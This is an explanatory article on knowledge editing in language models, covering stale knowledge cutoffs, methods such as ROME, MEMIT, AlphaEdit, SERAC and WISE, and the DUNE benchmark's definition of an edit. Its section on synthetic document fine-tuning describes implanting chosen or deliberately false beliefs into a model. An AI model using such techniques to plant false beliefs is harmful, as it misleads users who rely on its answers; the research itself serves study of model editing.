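# Knowledge editing in large language models: defining the problem and testing many kinds of edit with one benchmark

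## Why language models need correcting after training

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing what a trained language model answers on one chosen point without retraining it or disturbing its other answers. It is needed because a language model learns from text written before a certain date, and because a developer who later finds a mistake cannot look up an entry and correct it, as an encyclopaedia editor would.

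### Weights and prompts

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The estimates depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. A model usually has billions of them. The training software runs the model on a passage, compares its estimates with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely next time.

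Developers train language models in stages. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes pretraining on a huge amount of general text, then a stage on smaller, textbook-quality data, then a last stage that turns the result into an assistant. Anthropic lists the training data for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text that other models generated. Facts that appear often in the text affect the model's weights during training, and no one enters them directly.

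An answer can also come from the prompt, the text that the model receives when it is used. The prompt contains the user's question and may include instructions from the developer or passages found by a search tool. Suppose someone asks a model, "Who is the pope?" If its training text ended in 2024, the weights strongly favour "Francis". If the prompt also includes a news report of the election of Leo XIV in May 2025, "Leo XIV" becomes the more likely answer. The weights have not changed, so in the next conversation, without the report, the answer is "Francis" again.

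In late May 2025, journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle and the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked commercial assistants who the pope was. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis, who had died on 21 April, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. The case comes from the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which 22 public service media organisations assessed how assistants answer questions about the news. The EBU and BBC found significant accuracy problems in 20 percent of 2,709 answers, and outdated information was among the most common. ChatGPT and Copilot each cited a web page for their answer about the pope, so outdated model weights are probably only part of the explanation. In the study as a whole, some outdated answers came from outdated sources and others from assistants that misreported current ones.

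A correct passage in the prompt helps a great deal when a model's weights are out of date, provided that the system finds it and the prompt contains no older passage. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested this on one large change, Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which merged 63 provinces into 34 and redrew nearly all local units. Seven small models that had not learned of the reform answered 32–35 percent of the full question set correctly from their weights alone. On a subset of 1,262 questions, they answered 71–98 percent correctly when the prompt included a passage written after the reform. But when the prompt included both an old and a new passage from the same kind of source, 14–30 percent of their answers were out of date.

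### Why knowledge stops at a date

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. The specification of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026, and that of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for a model released on 1 September. Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* puts the gap between cutoff and release at about two months for Claude Opus 5 and thirteen months for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's knowledge becomes more out of date after release, since most providers do not alter the weights of a released version, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out.

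The stated cutoff date is also only a rough guide to what a model can answer. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which the scores dropped abruptly. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the drop came in September 2023, well before the declared cutoff in mid-2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Some of this decline reflects reluctance to answer rather than lack of knowledge, because the model declined to answer 95 percent of the questions in the last period. Even so, the pattern suggests that a model's knowledge becomes sparser before it ends, so the model can lack facts from before its cutoff.

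Outdated facts in a model can do harm because a user who does not know that a rule has changed has no reason to ask for the new one. In one test by Pęzik and colleagues, the prompt indirectly raised the question of whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for action. Llama 3.1 70B relied on older and less protective American thresholds. It did not indicate that its information might be out of date, although the European Union had made that level its biological limit in February 2024.

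### Why retraining is a poor way to fix one error

Retraining a leading model on newer text, the obvious remedy, is expensive and slow. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. The final run is also the smaller part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. Epoch AI also expects the longest runs to reach about nine months by around 2027.

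Nobody would spend such sums just to update the name of the pope. Developers train new models anyway, and including a correction in the next one costs almost nothing extra. Pęzik and colleagues wrote in 2025 that major updates were rare, but the wait between them has since become shorter, at least at some companies. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Fable 5 learned from data up to January 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.1, has a cutoff five months later. The cost argument is therefore strongest for corrections that cannot wait, and for organisations that run a model someone else trained and cannot train their own.

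A second weakness of retraining is that new training text does not delete the old text, and the web holds twelve years of pages that call Francis the pope. The Vietnamese study suggests that old text can still shape a model's answers. Of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen probed, 20 could usually name the new province when the question mentioned the reorganisation. Yet 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11 percent of plain questions about old addresses. Putting a date in front of the question ("as of" a month after the reform) brought six of the 20 to 100 percent, so the new fact was present in the weights but the models did not use it by default. Part of the effect comes from the wording, since naming an abolished district in the address makes the old province a more likely answer. When the question used a ward's new name, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 mostly gave the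 new province first, but three other models still often gave the old one. Retraining can thus add a fact without making it the model's default answer.

### The editing problem

In its simplest form, the problem involves an editor that takes two things, a model M and an edit e, and returns a model M′:

M′ = Edit(M, e)

Suppose a model M names Francis as the pope, and let e be the edit "Leo XIV is the pope." The edited model M′ should give the new answer to questions that the edit concerns, so it should answer "Leo XIV" when someone asks who the pope is. For every other question q, it should behave as before, so that M′(q) = M(q). Its explanation of photosynthesis, for example, should not change. Much of the difficulty lies in questions between these two cases, such as "Which country does the pope come from?", whose answer depends on the edit even though the edit does not mention a country.

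*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes editing in practice as changing a model's output for one prompt from an old answer to a new one, usually by updating the weights, and then checking whether the change has spread as far as it should and no further. *DUNE* (Akyürek, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader definition that also includes methods that leave the weights unchanged, store the edit as text and add it to the prompt when a relevant question arises. Under this definition, the edited "model" is the whole system the user interacts with, including both the weights and the stored text.

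Several established techniques can also change a model's answer from "Francis" to "Leo XIV", and editing is easy to confuse with them. Full retraining rebuilds the weights from scratch, so any answer can change. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, here perhaps a few dozen questions and answers about Leo XIV. It pushes the model towards those examples, but the ordinary procedure does nothing to protect its other answers. Akyürek and colleagues note that simple fine-tuning often falls short because the model overfits, meaning it learns the examples too literally, and because it loses things it had learned before, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning counts as editing when the person using it also sets out to keep the other answers unchanged.

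Continual learning trains a model on new text as it arrives, without anyone specifying in advance which answers should change. A model trained on every newspaper from May 2025 would probably learn who the new pope was, along with thousands of other things. Forgetting is a danger here too, and Pęzik and colleagues give it as one reason developers are slow to update released models this way.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge without replacing it. In the example, it would stop the model from naming Francis but leave open what the model should say instead. The boundary between unlearning and editing is not sharp. Hase and colleagues list unlearning sensitive information as an application of editing, and an edit that changes the answer to "I don't know" is very close to unlearning. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) similarly criticizes researchers for treating the two as separate problems despite their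 overlap.

An instruction in the prompt ("Remember that Leo XIV is now the pope") is the easiest of these remedies, but it lapses when the conversation ends and does not always work before then. Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100 percent of their answers. The instruction was weak because it gave only the date and left the models to infer the new province. A sentence naming the new province would presumably work better, but someone has to know which sentence to write and supply it every time. A system that stores the sentence and retrieves it whenever it is relevant counts as editing in the broader sense.

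### Four kinds of edit

The pope is a convenient example because the fact changed on a known day. Hase and colleagues note that researchers have also wanted to use editing to remove sensitive information and correct single factual mistakes. But users also complain of wrong sums, bad reasoning and prejudiced answers, and Akyürek and colleagues argue that a request to fix any of these is an edit too. Their DUNE benchmark, a collection of edits with questions to test them, covers four kinds of edit. The examples below are shortened from theirs.

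| Kind of edit | The edit | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| New information | On 10 January 2022 surgeons in Baltimore carried out the first successful transplant of a pig's heart into a human patient. | Which animal was the donor? |
| Arithmetic | 54 × 76 = 4,104 | A shop buys 76 dozen T-shirts at $54 a dozen. What does it pay? |
| Scientific principle | Without males, female tigers cannot produce offspring, and the population dies out. | What will happen if the only Siberian tigers left are female? |
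| Bias correction | It is wrong to assume that a woman's job will suffer because of her family obligations. | A man and a woman with young children apply for a job. Who will be less committed to work? |

In all four cases, the input is a model and an edit and the output is a corrected model, but the kinds of correction differ. A model trained before 2022 could not have learned about the transplant in training, whereas the product of 54 and 76 follows from rules that the model may already apply correctly to smaller numbers. The sentence about tigers states a principle, which the model must apply to a particular case to answer the question. The last edit specifies an inference to avoid rather than a missing fact, and a good answer to its question is that nobody can tell.

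These differences may hardly matter to the user, since in each case the model gave a bad answer and the user can say what is wrong in a plain sentence. This makes it attractive to use a single definition of an edit and a single test for all of them. But a method might successfully update the name of the current pope and fail to correct a prejudiced answer, and one overall score could hide that failure. Can one definition and one test cover all four kinds of edit, or do the kinds have too little in common for a shared score to mean much?

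## How an edit is made, and what input each method needs

Many editing methods accept only one form of input, which partly determines whether one definition of an edit can cover all four kinds. The pig-heart transplant fits easily into a triple of subject, relation and object. A sum such as "54 * 76 = 4104" is harder to fit, and a warning against a stereotype, such as one that begins "Assuming that the woman's job will suffer due to family obligations is wrong", hardly fits at all. The last two examples are edits that Akyürek and colleagues wrote for DUNE.

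### Fine-tuning and learned editors

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model with the edit itself as the training text. This requires access to the weights but accepts any wording, so both test edits can be used unchanged. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned each model on all the DUNE edits at once. The weakness is that training raises the probability of the edit sentence itself. The model isn't trained on questions about the price of 76 dozen T-shirts or the commitment of two job candidates, so any effect on those answers has to come from generalisation.

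Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that limiting how far the weights may move does not prevent overfitting to a single edit. Mixing in the original training data protects other answers better, but the model still fails to give the new answer when the question is reworded. Their method, MEND, trains a small second network to improve the fine-tuning step.

MEND starts from the gradient, which indicates how the error on the new answer would change with each weight. For a weight matrix with d rows and d columns the gradient has d² entries, or 100 million when d is 10,000. For a single token (a word or word fragment), however, it is the product of two vectors, or lists of numbers:

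gradient = δuᵀ

Here u is the input to the matrix and δ describes how the error depends on its output. MEND's network therefore needs only 2d numbers as input. It turns u and δ into adjusted vectors ũ and δ̃, and the edited weights are

W̃ = W − αδ̃ũᵀ

where α is a learned step size.

The MEND network learns from a set of example edits, each paired with a reworded question and an unrelated one. At each training step, the software applies one edit and measures how likely the edited model is to give the new answer to the reworded question and how much its predictions for the unrelated question have shifted. It then adjusts the MEND network without changing the original model. Training takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for a model with more than 10 billion parameters, but each model needs its own MEND network.

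MEND takes a question and an answer as input. For the sum, these can be "What is 54 × 76?" and "4,104." For the stereotype, someone has to write a question, perhaps the one about the two job candidates, and a good answer, such as "There is no way to tell." The edit then concerns that question, and the input no longer includes the general warning.

### Locate-then-edit: ROME and MEMIT

Locate-then-edit methods calculate the weight change from a formula and rely on a theory about where a model stores its facts. A model represents each token as a vector, which its layers update one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

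Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact such as the city of the Space Needle. They ran the model normally, then with noise added to the subject's name, then with the same noise but one internal vector restored to its normal value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at layer 15 for the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts contributed far more than attention did. The team inferred that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

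The editing method ROME treats W, the second weight matrix of one feed-forward layer, as a lookup table that maps a key vector k to a value vector v = Wk. For the triple (Catholic Church, head, Leo XIV), the key is the vector that enters W at the last token of "Catholic Church", averaged over about 50 short random texts placed before the name. The target value can't be computed directly, so ROME searches for a vector that would make the model complete "The head of the Catholic Church is" with "Leo XIV", while keeping its completions of "Catholic Church is a" close to what they were.

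The remaining step is to find a change Δ to W that links the key to its target value and disturbs other keys as little as possible. ROME requires an exact match for one fact. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edits thousands of facts at once. Requiring thousands of exact matches would probably create conflicts or damage the model, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains, so MEMIT looks for the best compromise.

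Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts and those of V₁ their target values. Let K₀ and V₀ hold the keys and values of facts to preserve. The best compromise is the Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term is the squared error on the new facts. The second is the preservation term, which grows as the old facts move, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much it counts. The unedited layer already gives the old values, so WK₀ = V₀ and the preservation term shrinks to λ‖ΔK₀‖². At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Δ is zero. Dividing by two gives

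((W + Δ)K₁ − V₁)K₁ᵀ + λΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0

Now write R = V₁ − WK₁ for the residual, the gap between the target values and the layer's present output. Collecting the terms in Δ gives

Δ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ

and therefore

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this solution for many locate-then-edit methods. The factor RK₁ᵀ pairs each gap with its key, and the inverse matrix reduces the change in directions in which the preserved keys have large components.

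A toy layer with two inputs and one output makes the compromise visible. Suppose W = (3, 1), and the output measures how strongly the layer favours "Leo XIV" as the head of a church. The Catholic Church has the key (1, 2), so its output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The target is 15, which makes the residual 10. The facts to preserve are the heads of the Church of England, with key (1, 0) and output 3, and of the Church of Scotland, with key (0, 1) and output 1. For these keys K₀K₀ᵀ is the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to

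Δ = 10 × (1, 2) / (5 + λ)

| λ | Δ | Catholic Church (target 15) | Church of England (should stay 3) | Church of Scotland (should stay 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | (2, 4) | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | (1, 2) | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 | (0.5, 1) | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 45 | (0.2, 0.4) | 6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

When λ is small, the edit succeeds, but the outputs for the two Protestant churches also move towards the pope. A large λ protects those outputs but leaves most of the edit undone. ROME's exact match corresponds to the first row. A real layer has thousands of outputs, each with its own row in W, and the same calculation applies to every row.

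The keys that a model stored in pretraining are unknown, so MEMIT estimates the average of kkᵀ from a sample of text and multiplies it by λ, typically 15,000. Because this λ multiplies an average, a value of 15,000 amounts to assuming that the layer holds 15,000 ordinary facts. The sample must also be varied enough for the inverse to exist. According to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), the old and new keys together must include as many independent vectors as a key has entries, which is two in the toy layer and 6,400 in GPT-2 XL.

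MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in the model GPT-J). The change to the first layer closes a sixth of the gap, the change to the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recalculates the keys after each step because every change affects the layers above it.

### Removing the compromise: AlphaEdit and MetaKE

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, avoid weighing old facts against new ones by allowing only changes that the preserved keys cannot detect. These changes, for which ΔK₀ = 0, form what they call the null space of K₀. If the toy layer had to preserve only the Church of England, with key (1, 0), any change of the form (0, b) would leave its output at exactly 3. A projection matrix P enforces this by setting the first entry of Δ to zero. AlphaEdit then minimises

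‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

where the second term keeps the change small. In a series of edits, a third term protects the earlier ones. For a single edit to the toy layer the expression is (2b − 10)² + b², which is smallest at b = 4. The new weights are (3, 5), so the Catholic Church reaches 13 and the Church of England stays at 3. But the Church of Scotland, now unprotected, jumps from 1 to 5. Had it stayed on the protected list, no free direction would have remained and AlphaEdit could have changed nothing.

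Real layers come close to that second situation. To build P, Fang and colleagues take keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find the independent directions in which those keys vary. Almost every direction is used at least slightly, so they count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the keys use it, is below 0.01. Their proof that preserved facts do not change therefore holds only approximately in practice, and only for the sampled keys. They made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B, using CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts. AlphaEdit scored 98.9 percent on the edits, against 65.7 percent for MEMIT. Its locality score was 67.9 percent, better than MEMIT's 51.6 but well below the unedited model's 89.5.

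A method from 2026 addresses a different weakness. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit choose the target value first and calculate the weight change afterwards, so the search for a target ignores how much of it the layer can take on. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, show that, in a simplified model of a single edit, the weight change closes only a share β of the gap:

β = ρ / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how freely the edit's key can move under the preservation constraint. For a first edit with MEMIT, it is k₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k₁. In the toy layer with λ = 5, ρ is 1 and β is one half, so the output rose by 5 instead of 10. In the AlphaEdit example, ρ is 4 and the output rose by 8. Across real edits on zsRE, a standard set of factual questions, the 95th percentile of ρ was 48.9 times the 5th. On CounterFact, the ratio was between four and five.

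MetaKE uses the result of the second step to adjust the first. It starts from an ordinary target value, calculates the weight change that this target would cause in the last edited layer, and runs the model as if the change were in place. It then adjusts the target according to how well the model gives the new answer and how little its answer to an unrelated prompt has changed. After several rounds, it passes the improved target to a standard update such as AlphaEdit's. Its input is still a fact with a marked subject and a new object, plus some unrelated prompts.

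That input suits neither test edit well. For the sum, "54 * 76" can serve as the subject and "4104" as the object, with the key taken at the token "76". But in the T-shirt problem the two numbers are in different sentences, so the vector at "76" may be very different from the stored key. Meng, Bau and colleagues note that they did not investigate numerical or logical knowledge. The stereotype has no obvious subject. *CounterMoral* (2026) works around this for moral judgements by applying ROME at the last token of the phrase that describes an action. "Assuming that a woman's job will suffer" would then be the subject and "wrong" the object. The edited model might well call the assumption wrong when someone states it, but the assumption does not appear in the question about the two candidates.

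### Memory beside the model: SERAC, GRACE and WISE

Another family of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and stores edits alongside them. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), from the team behind MEND, describes one such method, SERAC. It has three parts: a list of edits, a scope classifier that estimates whether an edit applies to a question, and a small "counterfactual" model that answers the question if one does.

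Suppose the list holds two edits, "Who is the pope? Leo XIV" and "54 * 76 = 4104", and a user asks, "Who leads the Catholic Church?" The classifier compares the question with each edit and returns, say, 0.92 for the first and 0.01 for the second. SERAC compares the highest score with a threshold of 0.5. Since 0.92 is above it, the question and the first edit go to the counterfactual model, which answers "Leo XIV". For a question about photosynthesis, both scores would be close to zero, and the original model would answer as before. A question like "Who was pope in 2015?" is harder to classify. If it scores 0.6 against the first edit, SERAC sends it to the counterfactual model, even though the original model could have answered it correctly.

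The classifier learns from example edits paired with questions inside and outside their scope. The counterfactual model learns separately, from edits paired with in-scope questions and the right answers. SERAC needs no access to the original model's weights, so it works with a model that someone else runs. It also accepts free text. In one experiment, the edit "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative" changed a chatbot's replies from praise for bananas to complaints that they were too sweet. Both test edits can therefore go in as written, but the classifier has to recognise that a problem about T-shirts falls within the scope of an edit that gives only an equation. Akyürek and colleagues trained a classifier for this purpose on DUNE's training examples. They replaced the counterfactual model with the original model, prompted to follow the edit.

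GRACE needs no training examples. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches a codebook to one layer of the model. When the model makes a mistake, GRACE stores the vector that entered the layer as a key. It then finds an output vector that produces the right answer, using 100 training steps. Each key has a radius. If a later question produces a vector within that radius, the stored output replaces the layer's own; otherwise the layer works normally. When a new edit falls close to an old one, GRACE widens the old radius if the two answers agree, and otherwise shrinks it and adds a second key.

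GRACE needs only a question and its corrected answer as input, but the operator must be able to read and replace the model's internal vectors. It can easily store an edit for "What is 54 × 76?", but a word problem using the same multiplication would benefit only if it produced a very similar vector. Likewise, an edit to one question about women and work would carry over to a second only if the two questions produced very similar vectors.

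In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how narrow this matching can be. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B, GRACE scored 0.93 on the edited questions and 0.08 on rewordings of them. Their alternative, WISE, copies the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, W, and trains only the copy, W′, on the edits. For each question, WISE calculates how much the layer's output would differ between W and W′, and uses W′ if the difference exceeds the smallest one recorded for any edit. Training also includes irrelevant examples, to widen the gap between the differences for edited and unrelated questions. To limit conflicts between edits, WISE divides them into groups, trains a random subset of the copy's weights on each group, and merges the results. In the same test, it scored 0.77 on the edited questions and 0.72 on rewordings. WISE needs access to the weights and takes question-answer pairs,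 so the stereotype again has to become a sample question.

### Retrieval and in-context editing

The edit can also go in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues stored all DUNE edits as text and used BM25, a search formula based on shared words, to find the closest match for each question. They then instructed the model in the prompt to answer using that edit. A second version found the match by comparing embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Both versions always supplied an edit, even when none was relevant to the question, which SERAC uses a threshold to prevent.

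Retrieval needs neither access to the weights nor edits in a fixed format, an advantage over MEMIT that *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) also points out. Both test edits can therefore be used word for word. The search may still fail to find the right edit. This is probably more likely for the T-shirt problem, which shares only two numbers with its equation, than for the question about Siberian tigers, which shares much of its vocabulary with the principle it tests. In the test condition called gold edit in context, the prompt always contains the correct edit, so the results show how well a model uses an edit once it has one. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that, for factual edits, a basic version of retrieval outperformed every weight-editing method they tested.

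A method called IKE adds worked examples to the prompt. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three types. "Copy" examples state a new fact, "update" examples apply it to a reworded prompt, and "retain" examples show a similar fact that stays the same. IKE picks the examples from a collection by their similarity to the edit and puts them in a fixed order.

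A variant, MO-IKE, uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to choose the examples and mix their order. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the training penalised whatever did not help the edit succeed, the system discarded every "retain" example, and in the case shown an unrelated fact changed too. The reward therefore has to cover more than the edit. IKE and MO-IKE work without the model's weights, but they need a stock of suitable examples. Collections of factual triples readily supply these, but someone would have to write them for sums or stereotypes.

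### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning also trains the model, but on much more text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. A language model proposes document types, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model brought up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

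The method needs a second model to write the documents, and either access to the weights or a service that trains the model on the user's documents. It can be used for any claim that someone can describe at length. For example, the documents could be shop invoices and school exercises that work through 54 × 76, or they could discuss why an assumption about working mothers is unfair. Slocum and colleagues tested claims about the world, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, but neither of these other kinds of edit. They also examined how firmly the claims took hold in the model.

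*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines synthetic document fine-tuning with in-context editing. Each training document follows a prompt that states its fact, and the model learns to predict the document but not the prompt. When the model is used, the prompt states the fact again. The combined method used about 200 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning in the same study. It implanted stronger beliefs than prompting alone, but they gave way more easily when challenged than beliefs implanted by the ordinary method.

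### Matching the edit to the input

| Method | Input for each edit | Needed in advance | Access to the model | "54 * 76 = 4104" | "Assuming … is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Any text | Nothing | Weights | As written | As written |
| MEND | Question and answer | Example edits with rewordings and unrelated questions | Weights | As a question and answer | Only as a sample question |
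| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, MetaKE | Triple with marked subject | Sample of ordinary text | Weights | With "54 * 76" as subject | Only with the action as subject |
| SERAC | Question and answer, or free text | Examples inside and outside the scope | Questions and answers only | As written | As written |
| GRACE | Question and answer | Nothing | Internal vectors | As a question and answer | Only as a sample question |
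| WISE | Question and answer | Irrelevant examples | Weights | As a question and answer | Only as a sample question |
| BM25, embeddings | Free text | Nothing | Prompt only | As written | As written |
| IKE, MO-IKE | A stated fact | Stock of worked examples | Prompt only | With new examples | With new examples |
| Synthetic documents | Description of a claim | A model to write documents | Weights or a training service | After expansion | After expansion |

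A language model can rewrite an edit into the form a method needs, so a mismatch of form does not always rule the method out. To compare AlphaEdit with synthetic documents, Slocum and colleagues split each long description into single-sentence claims and had Claude rephrase each one as a subject with an old and a new object. The rewrite then determines what the method edits. Turning a stereotype into one sample question, for example, makes the request much narrower than the sentence the user wrote, and a good score on that question would be little evidence that the rest of the edit worked.

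Limited access to a model can narrow the choice of method further. Akyürek and colleagues could not train GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Bard when they ran their tests in 2023, so they could use only retrieval and their version of SERAC. These two methods accept both test edits as written, so all four kinds of edit could still be applied to the three models.

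## What counts as an edit: from triples to sentences

ROME and its successors take a triple as input because their designers thought of an edit as a change to a triple. DUNE defines an edit as a sentence instead, which allows many more requests but makes it harder to tell when an edit has succeeded.

### Replacing one object with another

In the paper that introduced ROME, Meng and colleagues write a fact as (s, r, o), where s is the subject, r the relation and o the object. An edit puts a new object o* in place of the current one, oᶜ:

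(s, r, oᶜ) → (s, r, o*)

In the pope example, s is "Catholic Church", r is "head", oᶜ is "Francis" and o* is "Leo XIV". The subject and relation form the prompt "The head of the Catholic Church is", and the edit counts as successful if the model then assigns o* a higher probability than oᶜ. Triples also have a direction, so an edit that makes the model complete this prompt with "Leo XIV" doesn't necessarily help it complete "Leo XIV is the head of". Meng and colleagues note that changing both takes two edits.

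A slightly older definition, from *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021), is looser. It describes an edit as an input x (which can be any text), the model's current prediction y and a preferred alternative a. In one example, a model names "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the edit changes the answer to "Windhoek". In one of the paper's two tasks, the input was a claim that the model had to label true or false, so an edit reversed the label. Both tasks still dealt with encyclopaedic facts.

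Early datasets relied on triples partly because large collections of them already existed, and partly because a triple can be turned into tests with little extra work. The zsRE questions come from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which used them to train software to find facts in a text and enter them in a table. Crowd workers wrote one or more questions for each relation, so two wordings for "head of" would give two questions about every organisation in the data. De Cao and colleagues chose zsRE for these human-written rewordings, which let them check whether an edit to one question carried over to another.

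The dataset had two weaknesses as a test of editing. De Cao and colleagues chose each new answer from those to which the model already gave a relatively high probability. The unrelated question used to check for damage could be about anything, although an edit is most likely to damage closely related facts. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to fix both problems. Its edits are false statements to which the model gives a low probability, so if the model produces the new answer after an edit, the edit is probably the cause. Its locality queries are about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the old object.

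One edit, for example, changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine. Robert Millikan, also a physicist, should stay in physics. GPT-2 XL placed Millikan in medicine too after an edit with MEND, but not after an edit with ROME. With triples, one can find such neighbours by searching a database for other subjects with the same r and oᶜ. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports that CounterFact's developers adapted an existing set of reworded prompts and took further data from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The result has 21,919 records, with nearly 43,000 rewordings and more than 82,000 prompts about neighbours, probably too many to write by hand.

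### DUNE's two definitions

Akyürek and colleagues argue that models which understand ordinary language no longer need triples. They define an edit as any text in ordinary language that makes a model's answers adhere to "a fact, requirement, natural phenomenon, or preference". An edit query is a prompt that tests whether the model's answers reflect the edit. It can be a multiple-choice, short-answer or open-ended question, or an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

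A sentence can hold more than a triple, even in ordinary news. One DUNE edit reports that in June 2022 a Norwegian court found the Kongsberg attacker not criminally responsible because of paranoid schizophrenia, and sentenced him to compulsory mental treatment. Separate triples could record the finding, the diagnosis and the treatment, but not that the diagnosis was the reason for the finding.

Under the new definition, an edit also doesn't have to contain the answer to its test question. In a triple, that answer is o*, but in DUNE the model may have to infer it. Whoever writes the edit query therefore decides how far the edit should reach.

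### Five hard cases

One of DUNE's edits is 927 + 877 = 1,804. If a model already gives that answer, De Cao and colleagues' definition leaves nothing to edit, since the new answer a has to differ from the model's current answer y. Akyürek and colleagues' abstract describes an edit as an expression that "solicits a change in the model's outputs", which would also seem to exclude the sum. But their formal definition requires only that the outputs adhere to the edit, which a correct model's outputs already do. The benchmark fits the formal definition because it uses the same edits for every model, so a high score after editing means little without the score before it.

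Moral statements raise a different difficulty because no reference work can settle whether they are true. One of the paper's examples is "Assuming the female surgeons are less competent simply based on their gender is harmful." Such a statement still counts as an edit if it is read as a requirement on the model's outputs. The test is indirect, since the edit query invites the stereotype and the score is the share of answers that repeat it. A model can score well by declining to answer, as Llama 2 nearly always did, so a good score does not show that the model accepts the statement.

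DUNE's definition of an edit includes preferences, but its data doesn't. Akyürek and colleagues mention "Refrain from using boilerplate language" as an edit that DUNE can't yet test, because all its queries have short, fixed answers. SERAC's instruction to be negative about bananas, a year earlier, was also a preference edit, but it was limited to one topic. A rule against boilerplate applies to almost everything the model writes, so hardly any questions fall outside its scope. To check for side effects, an evaluator would have to look at other qualities of the same answers, such as whether they are still correct.

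False sentences raise the opposite problem. The triple definition covers them easily, and every edit in CounterFact is deliberately false. But DUNE's definition refers to adherence to a fact, and a strict reader could object that Pierre Curie's career in medicine is not a fact. That reading would exclude the most widely used test data in the field, and it conflicts with the DUNE paper's claim that any triple can become a sentence. It makes more sense to take "fact" as whatever the person making the edit presents as one. The issue doesn't arise in DUNE's edits, since they are meant to help a model answer correctly.

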